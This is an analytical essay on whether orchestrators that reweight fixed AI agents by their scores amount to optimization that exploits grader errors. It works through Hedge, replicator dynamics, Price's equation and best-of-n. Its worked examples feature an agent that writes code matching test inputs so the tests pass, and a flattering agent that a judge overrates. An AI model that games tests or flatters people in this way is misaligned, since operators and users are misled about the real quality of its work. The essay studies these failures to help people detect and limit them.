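# Can reweighting AI agents by their track records create unintended optimization pressure?

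## What a track-record orchestrator is and why the question arises

A track-record orchestrator is a program that divides work among several AI agents based on their past scores. These agents form an *agent pool*, which is often a handful of language models from different companies and sometimes one model running under different instructions. Each agent has a *weight*, its current share of the tasks or of the influence over a combined answer, and the weights sum to one. The orchestrator changes the weights but not the agents themselves.

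That last feature raises the safety question of whether a track-record orchestrator can exploit a grader's mistakes even though it trains no model. A model trained to raise a score will sometimes do so in the wrong way, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else useful. A track-record orchestrator also pushes toward higher scores, but only by keeping records and acting on them.

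### The loop

One round goes like this:

1. A task arrives.
2. The orchestrator picks an agent, with higher-weighted agents more likely to get the job, or it asks several agents and gives the higher-weighted ones more say in the combined answer.
3. A *scorer* grades the work. The scorer may be a test suite, a language model acting as judge, or the users' own ratings.
4. The orchestrator raises the weights of agents that scored well, which lowers the share left for the others, and waits for the next task.

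Designs differ mostly in step 4. The simplest keeps an average of each agent's past scores and favors the agent with the highest average. Hedge, the standard rule in the theory, multiplies each agent's weight by an exponential of its latest score. Under either rule, the agents themselves can stay unchanged. A *fixed agent* is one whose behavior on a given task does not change in response to scores or weights.

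### Three systems that run it

*ROUNDTABLE POLICY* (2025) describes a scheme in which several language models independently answer the same scientific question. A committee of grader models marks each answer from −100 to 100, with negative marks for wrong or misleading answers, and attaches a 95% confidence interval to each mark. A table records the mean of all the marks each answering model has received so far in each subject. When the system answers new questions, an aggregator model receives each model's answer and recorded mean, with an instruction to take those means into account. In one branch of mechanics, for example, the means were about 86 for ChatGPT, 72 for Llama and 67 for Gemini.

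The aggregator reads those marks and writes an answer without using a formula to turn them into weights, so a player's weight is whatever influence its record has on the text. The table is updated only in the earlier phase and stays fixed while the system answers new questions. No model's parameters change in either phase, yet the paper calls the table "learned" and compares it to a "track record". It reports average gains of 13.01% and 11.04% over single models on its two benchmarks. Grader models did the scoring, and on the second benchmark, which asks for research proposals, they had no human-written reference answer to compare against. The proposals may be better, but the gain on that benchmark measures the graders' preference for them.

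A cleaner scorer appears in Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, a system that puts exam-style questions to three inexpensive models. Its optional routing module keeps a moving average for each agent:

new average = α × latest result + (1 − α) × old average

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old results lose weight. If α is 0.2 and the old average is 0.70, a correct answer (counted as 1) raises the average to 0.76, and a wrong one (counted as 0) lowers it to 0.56. The module tracks four such averages, for correctness, response time, cost and stability (timeouts and malformed output), and combines them into one rating per agent.

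In the default setup, the system still queries all three agents on every question. The ratings only determine which model splits the question into parts and which one merges the analyses into a final answer. Compared with fixed routing, accuracy rose from 0.813 to 0.820 on one benchmark and from 0.733 to 0.753 on a harder one, but Zhou and Chan report that neither gain is statistically significant. This is weak evidence that track records help. The scorer makes few mistakes here because the benchmarks supply correct answers. A live deployment has no answer key, so problems could start with whatever replaces it. Zhou and Chan write that a deployment would need substitutes such as a verifier model's scores or delayed feedback from users.

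The best-known case, GPT-5, had hundreds of millions of users. When it came out in August 2025, it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each query. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. GPT-5 fits the loop more loosely than the other two systems do because its router is itself a trained model that uses the content of the conversation, so "nothing is trained" holds only for the models it chooses between. Two of the three signals reflect what users like, and one thing they like is speed. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company shortened the default thinking time of a later model after observing that people preferred faster responses. People made that change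 without a router, but a router trained on preferences would receive the same signal.

The router did not last long as the default. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some users resented losing control and some developers complained of worse performance. OpenAI fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users could soon choose manually between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for its free and cheapest plans. In March 2026 it moved the feature into a configuration menu for paying users, and in June it offered them a setting that let the instant model switch to a higher level of reasoning automatically. By late October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro subscribers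 on the web to pick a thinking level themselves, while the Business plan kept an automatic setting.

OpenAI had also used the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it had picked for them, according to its *Model Release Notes* for October 2025. This use had nothing to do with track records. An operator can always overrule the weights in this way.

We can conclude little about the design from one product's retreat. Researchers and founders who spoke to Goldman expected routing to stay, partly because a company can upgrade one model in a pool without retraining everything else.

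### Scores, true value and regret

Whether reweighting goes wrong depends on the gap between the scores and what the operator wants. Suppose a pool of ten fixed agents repairs software bugs, and a test suite scores the repairs. An agent's *score* is the share of its repairs that pass the tests. Its *true value* is how good its work is by the operator's standard, which here is the share of its repairs that work for customers. *Score error* is score minus true value.

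| Agents | Score | True value | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary agents, each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| One careful agent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One overrated agent | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

The overrated agent habitually writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and it did so before the orchestrator existed. Such a repair scores 1 but has a true value of 0, so its score error is +1. A sound repair that fails a badly written test has a score error of −1.

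*Regret* is the total for the best single agent in the pool minus the orchestrator's total. Suppose 100 bugs arrive and the orchestrator gives ten to each agent. About 63 repairs pass the tests. The overrated agent alone would have passed 80, so the *score regret* is 17. About 60 repairs really work, and the careful agent alone would have managed 70, so the *true regret* is 10. If the orchestrator instead gives all 100 bugs to the overrated agent, score regret falls to zero, the lowest that any fixed choice of agent can achieve, but true regret doubles to 20.

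The orchestrator has more information when the scorer grades more agents. Under *full feedback*, every agent attempts every bug, and the test suite grades all ten repairs even though the operator ships only one. Under *bandit feedback*, the scorer grades only the agent that got the job, so nobody learns what the other agents would have scored on that bug. *ROUNDTABLE POLICY* builds its table from full feedback. The GPT-5 router was closer to bandit feedback, because a user who read the fast model's reply couldn't judge the reply the reasoning model would have written.

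### Two intuitions that point opposite ways

Many engineers' first reaction is that a system like this cannot learn to cheat because nothing in it learns, and there is a serious argument for this view. Training can produce behavior that nobody had seen before, since it alters the model itself and keeps whatever raises the score. Reweighting leaves the agents unchanged, so if none of the ten writes code that recognizes test inputs, no sequence of weights will make one of them start. The operator can also examine all ten agents before switching the system on, read its entire state as ten numbers, and undo everything it has "learned" by setting each weight back to one tenth.

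The closest worked-out safety proposal is the open agency model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In this model, people supply goals as prompts, varied generative models propose plans, varied and independent critics help choose among them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Most proposals are discarded. Drexler offers the model as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as one opaque agent that forms its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out. Different systems plan, judge and act, and the plans are written out where others can inspect them. Drexler argues that this separation makes imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic.

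The proposal only partly supports the first intuition. Drexler stresses that it specifies roles and relationships but not which systems fill them, so a very capable model could hold any of the roles. The proposal also depends on the critics being diverse and independent. A track-record orchestrator often has one scorer, which it consults repeatedly. If that scorer has a blind spot, every round adds the same mistake to the record, whereas several unrelated critics might have caught it.

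The opposing intuition is that choosing by score is already optimization, whoever or whatever does the choosing. Suppose a call center sends more calls to the employees whose calls are shortest. One employee has always hung up on difficult customers, which keeps their calls short, so they soon answer most of the phones. The center now hangs up on customers far more often, even though no employee has learned anything or changed how they work.

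The same thing can happen in the bug-fixing pool. With full feedback, a rule that favors the highest average score will eventually give nearly all the work to the overrated agent. The share of repairs that pass the tests then rises from 63% to 80%, while the share that actually work falls from 60% to 50%. Someone who saw only the repairs would have trouble telling this system from a single model that had learned during training to fool the tests.

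I think both intuitions are sound, but they are about different things. The first is about the agents, which don't change, and the second is about the system, whose behavior is a weighted mixture of theirs and changes whenever the weights do. *Optimization pressure* is the degree to which a process shifts a system's behavior toward whatever raises the score. It is a property of the system, so it can exist even if the agents stay the same. It isn't in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong, because the operator built the orchestrator to shift work toward high scorers.

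Scores can rise because weight moves to agents that do better work or because it moves to agents the scorer overrates. The second, bad case is *evaluator exploitation*, a rise in score that comes from the scorer's errors rather than from better work. Any change in the average score equals the change in average true value plus the change in average score error. If the agents and the mix of tasks stay fixed, only the weights can change either one.

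In the pool of ten, shifting from equal weights to the overrated agent alone raises the average score by 0.17. True value falls by 0.10, while score error rises by 0.27. When the same rule runs on the other nine agents, it shifts weight to the careful agent, and the average score rises from 0.61 to 0.70, entirely because the work is better. An operator who watches only the scores would see an improvement in both cases, and a larger one in the case where the work got worse.

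## Write down the update rule and find what it maximizes

How quickly a pool drifts toward an overrated agent depends on the rule that updates the weights. Hedge is the natural one to start with, and it fits on one line. If agent i has weight wᵢ and its latest score is sᵢ, then

new wᵢ = wᵢ × exp(η × sᵢ) / Z

The Greek letter η (eta) is the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly one score changes the weights. Z is the sum of wⱼ × exp(η × sⱼ) over all the agents, and dividing by it makes the new weights sum to one.

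A single round changes little. If two agents score 0.75 and 0.70 and η is 0.1, the ratio of the higher scorer's weight to the other's grows by a factor of exp(0.005), or about half a percent. But these factors multiply over rounds, so each agent's weight is proportional to its starting weight times exp(η × its total score), regardless of the order in which the scores arrived.

### Nine honest agents and a flatterer

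Suppose a language model judges a pool of ten agents that answer customers' questions. Nine have both a score and a true value of 0.70. The tenth is a flatterer, which praises the question, agrees with whatever the customer believes and is often wrong. Its true value is 0.50, but the judge scores it 0.75 because of its tone. Every agent answers every question, each starts with a tenth of the weight, and η is 0.1. For simplicity, each agent receives exactly its average score in every round.

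| Rounds | Flatterer's weight | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.705 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 23% | 0.712 | 0.65 |
| 439 | 50% | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| 700 | 79% | 0.739 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.747 | 0.51 |

At the start, the other nine agents together have nine times the flatterer's weight. The flatterer gains on them by a factor of exp(0.005) per round, so it holds half the total weight after ln(9)/0.005, or about 439, rounds. Over the full 1,000 rounds, the average score rises by 0.042 while true value falls by 0.169, about four times as much.

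Real scores are noisier than this. If the judge gave each answer only a pass or a fail, luck could move the halfway point by hundreds of rounds in either direction, but the flatterer would still win in the long run. With a smaller lead, it would just take longer. If the flatterer scored 0.705, it would need about 4,390 rounds to reach half the weight.

### What Hedge maximizes

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, describe a family of methods that includes Hedge, called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each method in it picks the weights that maximize the total past score minus a penalty, and the methods differ in their penalties. When all agents start equal, Hedge's choice amounts to maximizing

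(weighted average of the agents' total scores) − (1/η) × KL

where KL is the *KL divergence*, a measure, in nats, of how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The score term alone would give everything to the top scorer. The penalty holds the weights near where they began. Since total scores keep growing and the KL divergence cannot exceed a fixed ceiling (the logarithm of the number of agents), the score term wins in the end if one agent keeps its lead. True value appears nowhere in the expression. Neither does it appear in the guarantee that makes Hedge popular, which is that its total score will not fall far behind the best single agent's.

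This objective has the same form as the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a developer trains a model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty of β × KL for moving away from the original model. As *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes, the best possible policy under that objective gives each response its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Replacing responses with agents gives Hedge's formula. With steady scores, Hedge's weights after T rounds are exactly the RLHF optimum for β = 1/(η × T), so at round 1,000 of the flatterer example β is 0.01. In RLHF the developer normally chooses β and keeps it fixed, but an operator who keeps running Hedge lowers β every round, perhaps without having thought of it as a setting.

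### The same equation in two other fields

Evolutionary biologists have their own version of Hedge. When η is small, exp(η × sᵢ) is close to 1 + η × sᵢ, and the update becomes

change in wᵢ ≈ η × wᵢ × (sᵢ − average score)

This is the *replicator equation*, in which weights are the shares of different types in a population and scores are their fitness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as "grow what is above average" and treats it as the limit of a learning rule as the steps shrink. Börgers and Sarin proved one such result in 1997 for a simple rule called Cross learning. In the flatterer example, scores are constant, so Hedge's weights lie exactly on the replicator curve at every round.

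The match with reinforcement learning takes a little more work. A *policy* there is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In the simplest, "tabular" case there is one situation and one adjustable number per action, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Replace actions with agents and probabilities with weights. The ordinary policy gradient, the direction that raises the average score fastest per unit of change in the numbers, then adds

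η × wᵢ × (sᵢ − average score)

to agent i's number. The *natural* policy gradient measures distance by how far the probabilities move, and it gets there by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix, the Fisher information. For this kind of table, the Fisher matrix turns any list of numbers xᵢ into wᵢ × (xᵢ − average x). Inverting it therefore strips the factor wᵢ from the ordinary gradient and leaves sᵢ − average score. Adding η times that to each agent's number multiplies its weight by exp(η × sᵢ), apart from a factor common to all the agents, which Z absorbs. That is Hedge, for steps of any size. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, credit Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) with connecting replicator dynamics to natural gradient learning.

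So the orchestrator runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with a very small set of actions. This algorithm can adapt faster than the ordinary gradient, whose extra wᵢ keeps updates small for an option with a small weight, even when that option is the best one available. Hennes and colleagues show the effect in a coin-matching game against an opponent that plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge's regret stays nearly constant however long the game lasts. The ordinary gradient's regret grows with the length of the game, and it grows in direct proportion when the game includes a useless third option that always forfeits the round. In the flatterer's pool, the ordinary gradient would need about 2,390 rounds to bring the flatterer to half the weight, compared with 439 for Hedge at the same learning rate.

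### Every trait that goes with the score

Biologists also worked out what happens to the other characteristics of a population under selection. Let z be any trait that can be written as a number for each agent, such as the average length of its answers or how often it reveals private data. The system's average z is the sum of wᵢ × zᵢ. If the agents are fixed, only the weights can change it, so the replicator equation gives

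rate of change of average z = η × Σ wᵢ × zᵢ × (sᵢ − average score) = η × Cov(z, score)

The covariance, which counts each agent in proportion to its current weight, is positive when agents with more of the trait than average also tend to score above average. A trait therefore grows whenever it correlates with high scores, whether or not it caused them and whether or not anyone wanted it.

George Price published the general form in 1970. It holds for steps of any size if each agent's growth factor (new weight divided by old weight) replaces η × score. Price's equation also has a second term for traits that change within individuals, which is zero for fixed agents.

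Set z to the score itself, and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. The average score can't fall while the agents' scores hold steady. Then set z to true value. Since score is true value plus score error,

Cov(true value, score) = Var(true value) + Cov(true value, score error)

The variance is the shift toward better agents that the operator wanted. The other term is negative when the scorer overrates weak agents more than strong ones. In the flatterer's pool, at equal weights, the variance is 0.0036 and the other term is −0.0045. The sum is −0.0009, so true value initially falls by 0.00009 per round. It falls almost three times as fast when the flatterer holds half the weight, then more slowly as less weight is left to move to the flatterer.

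This split shows which errors matter. If the judge had overrated the flatterer by 0.15, its score would have been 0.65, and Hedge would have driven its weight toward zero despite the mistake. A judge that overrates every agent by 0.25 doesn't distort the weights, because an error common to all agents has no covariance with anything. An operator therefore needs to know how a scorer's errors differ from one agent to the next, which a single figure for average accuracy doesn't show.

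The sign can also change during a run. The bug-fixing pool has eight ordinary agents at 0.60, a careful one at 0.70 and an overrated one that scores 0.80 but is worth 0.50. Suppose the overrated agent starts with 1% of the weight, the others split the rest equally, and η stays at 0.1. True value first rises from 0.610 to 0.619 at about round 132, because the careful agent gains weight relative to the eight ordinary ones. An operator who checked at round 100 would therefore correctly find that the orchestrator was helping. By round 208, true value is back at 0.610, and it then falls toward 0.50.

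### Hitchhikers in trained models

Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way in a language model a *hitchhiker*. They tested Price's equation on models during reinforcement learning.

In their most relevant experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured how often the model followed wrong ones. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect of a wrong suggestion ended near zero. When they were right half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion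 in one training run in three. At 75% and 90%, this happened in two runs in three. The covariances from each step added up to the measured change to within 0.016.

The scorer in this experiment graded arithmetic against a correct answer key and made no mistakes. Deference to the user spread because deferring often led to the right answer on the training questions. So a pool with a perfect scorer can still amplify a trait its operator would object to, if that trait correlates with high scores on the tasks the pool receives.

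In a toy model with 8,192 possible prompt-and-response pairs, Soubki and colleagues also found the limit that the formula implies. A trait correlated with reward grew, but even a strong correlation could not increase a trait that no pair displayed.

They present the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints and say it does not forecast a training run. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) helps explain why forecasting is hard. All responses in a neural network share the same parameters, so making one more likely makes others more likely too, and the geometry of those parameters affects the result. The paper uses that geometry to explain why ordinary gradients favor longer responses and why changing the prompt and length budget can reverse the trend. The agents in a pool are not linked in this way. Each agent's weight rises or falls on its own scores, and if those are steady, ten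 numbers determine the system's future. The flatterer's takeover could therefore have been calculated before the first customer wrote in.

### Leaders and moving averages

Some orchestrators don't use Hedge and instead send every task to the agent with the best record so far. Hedge approaches this rule as its learning rate grows and the penalty shrinks to zero. In the flatterer's pool, the rule gives the flatterer all the work from the second round, and true value drops immediately to 0.50. A lead of 0.001 would be enough to cause this. With noisy scores, an agent can also get all the work by luck and lose it a few rounds later.

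Moving averages behave differently, because they forget. Hedge adds scores up, so a lead of 0.05 per round becomes a lead of 50 points after 1,000 rounds. A moving average like the one in *ORCH*'s routing module never gets above 0.75 for the flatterer, and the lead stays at 0.05 however long the system runs. What happens next depends on how the program turns averages into weights:

- If weights are proportional to the averages, the flatterer ends up with 10.6% of the work, barely more than it started with.
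- If weights are proportional to exp(10 × average), it settles at 15.5%, where Hedge would have put it after 100 rounds, and stays there.
- If the highest average takes everything, it gets 100%.

All three designs keep the same record, and an operator could truthfully describe each as "routing by moving average". That description omits how each design turns the record into routing decisions, which determines how much influence the flatterer gains.

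### Reinforcement learning that mostly moved weights

The algebra so far shows that reweighting agents is a form of reinforcement learning. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give evidence of the reverse, that reinforcement learning can act mostly by reweighting. They built language models that behave like a mixture of several fixed policies, then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training could change anything in the model, but it mostly changed the proportions of the mixture.

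They begin with a proposition about the idealized case, in which the policies are fixed and the ordinary policy gradient adjusts only the weights, in continuous time. Provided the policies' average rewards are not all equal, two things follow:

- *Concentration*: the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
- *Amplification*: if two policies tie for the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio between them keeps growing in its favor.

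Hedge also concentrates weight, since an agent that trails by a steady amount sees its weight relative to the leader's shrink by the same factor every round. But Hedge doesn't amplify existing leads, because two agents with equal scores receive equal factors and the ratio of their weights stays the same. The ordinary gradient does amplify them, because its extra wᵢ gives the policy with more weight larger updates. For an operator, this is a small advantage of Hedge, since an early lucky lead stops growing once the scores are equal.

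The main experiment uses two policies, Alice and Bob, and multiple-choice science questions labeled A or B. Alice answers correctly on questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. Bob does the opposite. The questions under the two labels are identical. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts, half in each role, until it opened its replies with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" about equally often. They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labeled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name.

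The model became Alice almost every time. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 65.1%, while accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions. Training on label B instead selected Bob and ruined performance on A. Accuracy on A less than doubled even though Alice's share doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their test procedure, which always took the model's most likely output and so magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

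The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and with two different question sets in place of the artificial labels. It was less consistent when the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese, and a model trained toward the Chinese policy occasionally went back to English.

A larger version has six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. The researchers trained on 4,800 prompts with labels A, D and F. The only policy that answers all three grew from a small share of the model's behavior to nearly all of it. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three.

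Their last experiment replaces the labels with years. Each of three policies answers questions dated up to a cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The fine-tuning data mixed the 2024, 2025 and 2026 policies at 80%, 15% and 5%, and the model initially followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After further training on questions from 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 was zero throughout.

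In that first round of training, the 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward because both answer questions from 2025. The 2025 policy started with the larger share and ended with 81%. If Hedge had reweighted the policies from the intended mix, it would have kept their ratio at three to one, and the 2025 policy would have ended with at most 75%. The observed 81% looks more like amplification, but the shares after fine-tuning did not match the intended mix exactly, so this figure alone is not enough to confirm it.

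Barzdukas and colleagues say that these models are artificial. They designed each policy to be separate and made most of them announce their names, and a model trained in the normal way may not contain policies so clearly separated or labeled. That makes the experiments a weaker guide to ordinary training, but it matters much less for a pool, where the agents are separate and the operator has a list of their names. An orchestrator that keeps one record per agent and has only handled tasks labeled A would give the first task labeled B to Alice.

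### Varied tasks and strategies that work everywhere

A narrow set of tasks let Alice win while being useless elsewhere. Scoring agents on a wide variety of tasks might prevent this, but it could also favor reward-seeking agents. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

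Suppose training covers a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is rewarded in one task out of a hundred, so training rarely strengthens it. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will score highly, is rewarded in all hundred. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of this competition, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, as long as there are enough kinds of task. The evidence from real models is less settled. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested the idea on OpenAI's o3 and reported that training increased reward-seeking, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

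The same logic applies to agents in a pool, and the mechanism is more certain there. Suppose the judge overrates the flatterer on only one kind of question in ten. The flatterer's average score is then 0.525, and Hedge drives its weight toward zero. It wins in the original example because the judge overrates its tone on every question. Variety in the questions therefore filters out agents whose tricks work on only a few kinds of question and leaves those whose tricks work on the scorer itself. If one judge grades everything, pleasing that judge works everywhere, but if a test suite grades the code and a language model grades the prose, flattery raises scores only on the prose.

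Keeping a separate record for each subject, as *ROUNDTABLE POLICY* does, removes the filter. The flatterer that the judge overrates on one kind of question would lose overall, but it would win that subject 0.75 to 0.70 and come to dominate it. An operator must choose between a single record, which rewards tricks that work across subjects, and separate records, which also reward tricks that work in only one.

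A pool is more vulnerable than a network to general strategies such as flattery. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a general strategy wins only if it transfers between tasks better than the model can learn local skills. Transfer in a network is uncertain, since strengthening flattery on tax questions may do little for flattery on medical ones. In a pool that keeps a single record per agent across all topics, transfer is automatic, because the weight a flatterer earns on tax questions also applies to medical questions.

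### Behavior that reweighting cannot invent

A trained learner can invent new behavior, while reweighting can only choose among what the agents already do. The formal difference is smaller, because Soubki and colleagues' version of Price's equation assumes that training never gives probability to an output that had none before. Under that assumption, reinforcement learning is also reweighting. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so training can make a one-in-a-million response common, then do the same for variations of it that the model now produces. Researchers disagree about how much of training's benefit comes from new abilities of this kind. Barzdukas and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yue and others suggesting that training mostly strengthens abilities the model already had.

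Reweighting adds no new behavior, so the damage it can do is limited. Whatever the judge gets wrong, the average true value in the flatterer's pool stays between 0.50 and 0.70, and an operator can calculate that range before the first round. The range stops being valid when a supplier updates a model, someone adds an agent, or the orchestrator merges several answers into a text that no agent wrote.

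## Measure how much selection the system can apply

An orchestrator that assigns each task to one of ten fixed agents can make a behavior at most ten times as common as it was under equal weights. If one answer in 10,000 leaked a customer's address when the ten agents shared the work equally, reweighting can raise that rate to at most one in 1,000. The rate reaches that limit only if a single agent wrote all the leaking answers and now receives every task.

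Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that agent i gives answer y to a certain task. With N equally weighted agents, the system gives that answer with probability (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(y). If each agent instead has weight wᵢ, the probability is Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(y). Since no weight exceeds 1, this is at most N times the probability under equal weights. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, taken over the answers the reweighted system gives, so it cannot exceed ln N. That is 2.3 nats for ten agents and 4.6 for a hundred. This limit applies to each task, whatever the learning rate, the number of rounds or the quality of the scorer.

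In the flatterer's pool, the weights have moved 0.07 nats after 200 rounds, 0.51 when the flatterer is doing half the work, and 1.96 after 1,000 rounds. Behavior can't move more than the weights do, but it can move less, because shifting work between two agents that would write the same answer doesn't change the output. Unequal starting weights raise the ceiling, because an agent that begins with 1% of the work can become a hundred times as common, which is 4.6 nats even in a pool of ten.

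### Choosing agents and choosing answers

*Best-of-n sampling*, another common method, also selects without training anything. A model writes n answers to the same question, a scorer grades them, and the program keeps the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the method's KL divergence from the original model is only bounded above by log n − (n−1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact value.

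The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score, so that each has a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n draws lands at u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the average logarithm of that density. It assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice, which is nearly true for long texts but not for short ones. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the formula grows without limit as n increases but the actual KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

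| Candidates | Choosing an agent, at most | Best-of-n, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 nats | 1.40 nats |
| 100 | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |
| 1,000 | 6.91 nats | 5.91 nats |

By this measure, reweighting a pool of ten agents can apply more selection than best-of-10, and best-of-n needs about 26 samples to match it. But the two methods exploit different mistakes in the scorer. Suppose one answer in a hundred, from any agent, contains a phrase that fools the scorer. Best-of-100 will have at least one such answer to choose from 63% of the time, starting with the first question. Reweighting by track record can't exploit the phrase, because every agent benefits from it equally.

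Suppose only one agent uses the phrase, in one answer out of a hundred, and the phrase raises an answer's score from 0.70 to 1. That agent's average score is then 0.703. Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about 7,300 rounds to give the agent half the work. Even if the agent did all the work, only one answer in a hundred would contain the phrase.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes how best-of-n selection can exploit rare defects. At n = 64, about half of the answers it keeps come from the top 1% of scores, so a defect confined to that 1% can decide the results while barely changing any average. A track record is an average, so it mostly misses rare defects and picks up steady ones. If all of a model's answers flatter the customer equally, best-of-n cannot use flattery to choose among them, but reweighting by track record can shift work to that model from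 the others. An orchestrator that reweights this way therefore exploits errors that an agent triggers repeatedly, even if none of them is large.

### The winner's curse

The agent with the best record is usually overrated, even if the scorer is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this effect for decisions in general. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This average error rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2.5 with a hundred. The last figure is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest of a hundred normal draws, which Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* shows how to compute.

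The estimates don't have to be normally distributed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that only requires them to be right on average. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which averages zero.

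The curse is strongest when the options are equally good, because luck alone then determines the winner. It weakens as true values spread out, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a mistake in that paper's simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54, not 0.22. Errors shared by all the options reduce the curse, whereas independent errors increase it. A week of unusually easy questions raises every agent's score, so it doesn't affect which agent wins. An operator can therefore reduce the curse by grading all the agents on the same tasks.

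How long the record is also matters. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that the average overrating of a chosen option is at most

σ × √(2 × I / n)

where σ measures the noise in one score, n is the number of scores behind each average, and I is how much information the choice carries about the noise. With N agents, I is at most ln N, the same quantity that limits how far behavior can move. It is smaller when one agent is clearly better, since luck then has less say in the choice. It is also smaller when the orchestrator spreads its choice. Picking at random among the top three of ten equal agents reduces the ceiling by more than a quarter, which is one argument for weight caps.

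Noise shrinks as n grows, but a scorer's lasting bias toward an agent does not. The table compares the two for a judge that passes or fails each answer. The middle column is for ten equally good agents that each pass 70% of the time.

| Tasks on each agent's record | Overrating of the leader by luck | Overrating of the flatterer by bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
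| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.25 |

A longer record helps the flatterer. After 100 tasks, the luckiest of its nine honest rivals averages about 0.77, slightly ahead of the flatterer's typical 0.75. After 1,000, the luckiest rival's average falls to about 0.72, and the flatterer usually leads. An operator who waits for more data before trusting the ranking will get a reliable ranking of scores, but the worst agent will usually be first.

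### When more selection starts to hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked what happens to true value as selection gets stronger. They studied methods with a single dial, such as n in best-of-n, that steadily shifts probability toward higher scores. Hedge with steady scores is another such method, with the number of rounds as the dial. They describe four possible curves, and small pools can produce all of them:

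- *Steady improvement.* The bug-fixing pool does this if the operator removes the overrated agent.
- *A rise, then a fall.* Khalaf and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the peak the hacking threshold. The bug-fixing pool does it when the overrated agent starts with 1% of the work, and its threshold is round 132.
- *A fall, then a rise*, which they call reward grokking. Replace one of the flatterer's nine rivals with an excellent agent whose score and true value are both 0.76. True value falls from 0.686 to 0.669 by about round 430, is back where it started by about round 916, and then climbs toward 0.76.
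- *Immediate decline*, as in the original flatterer's pool.

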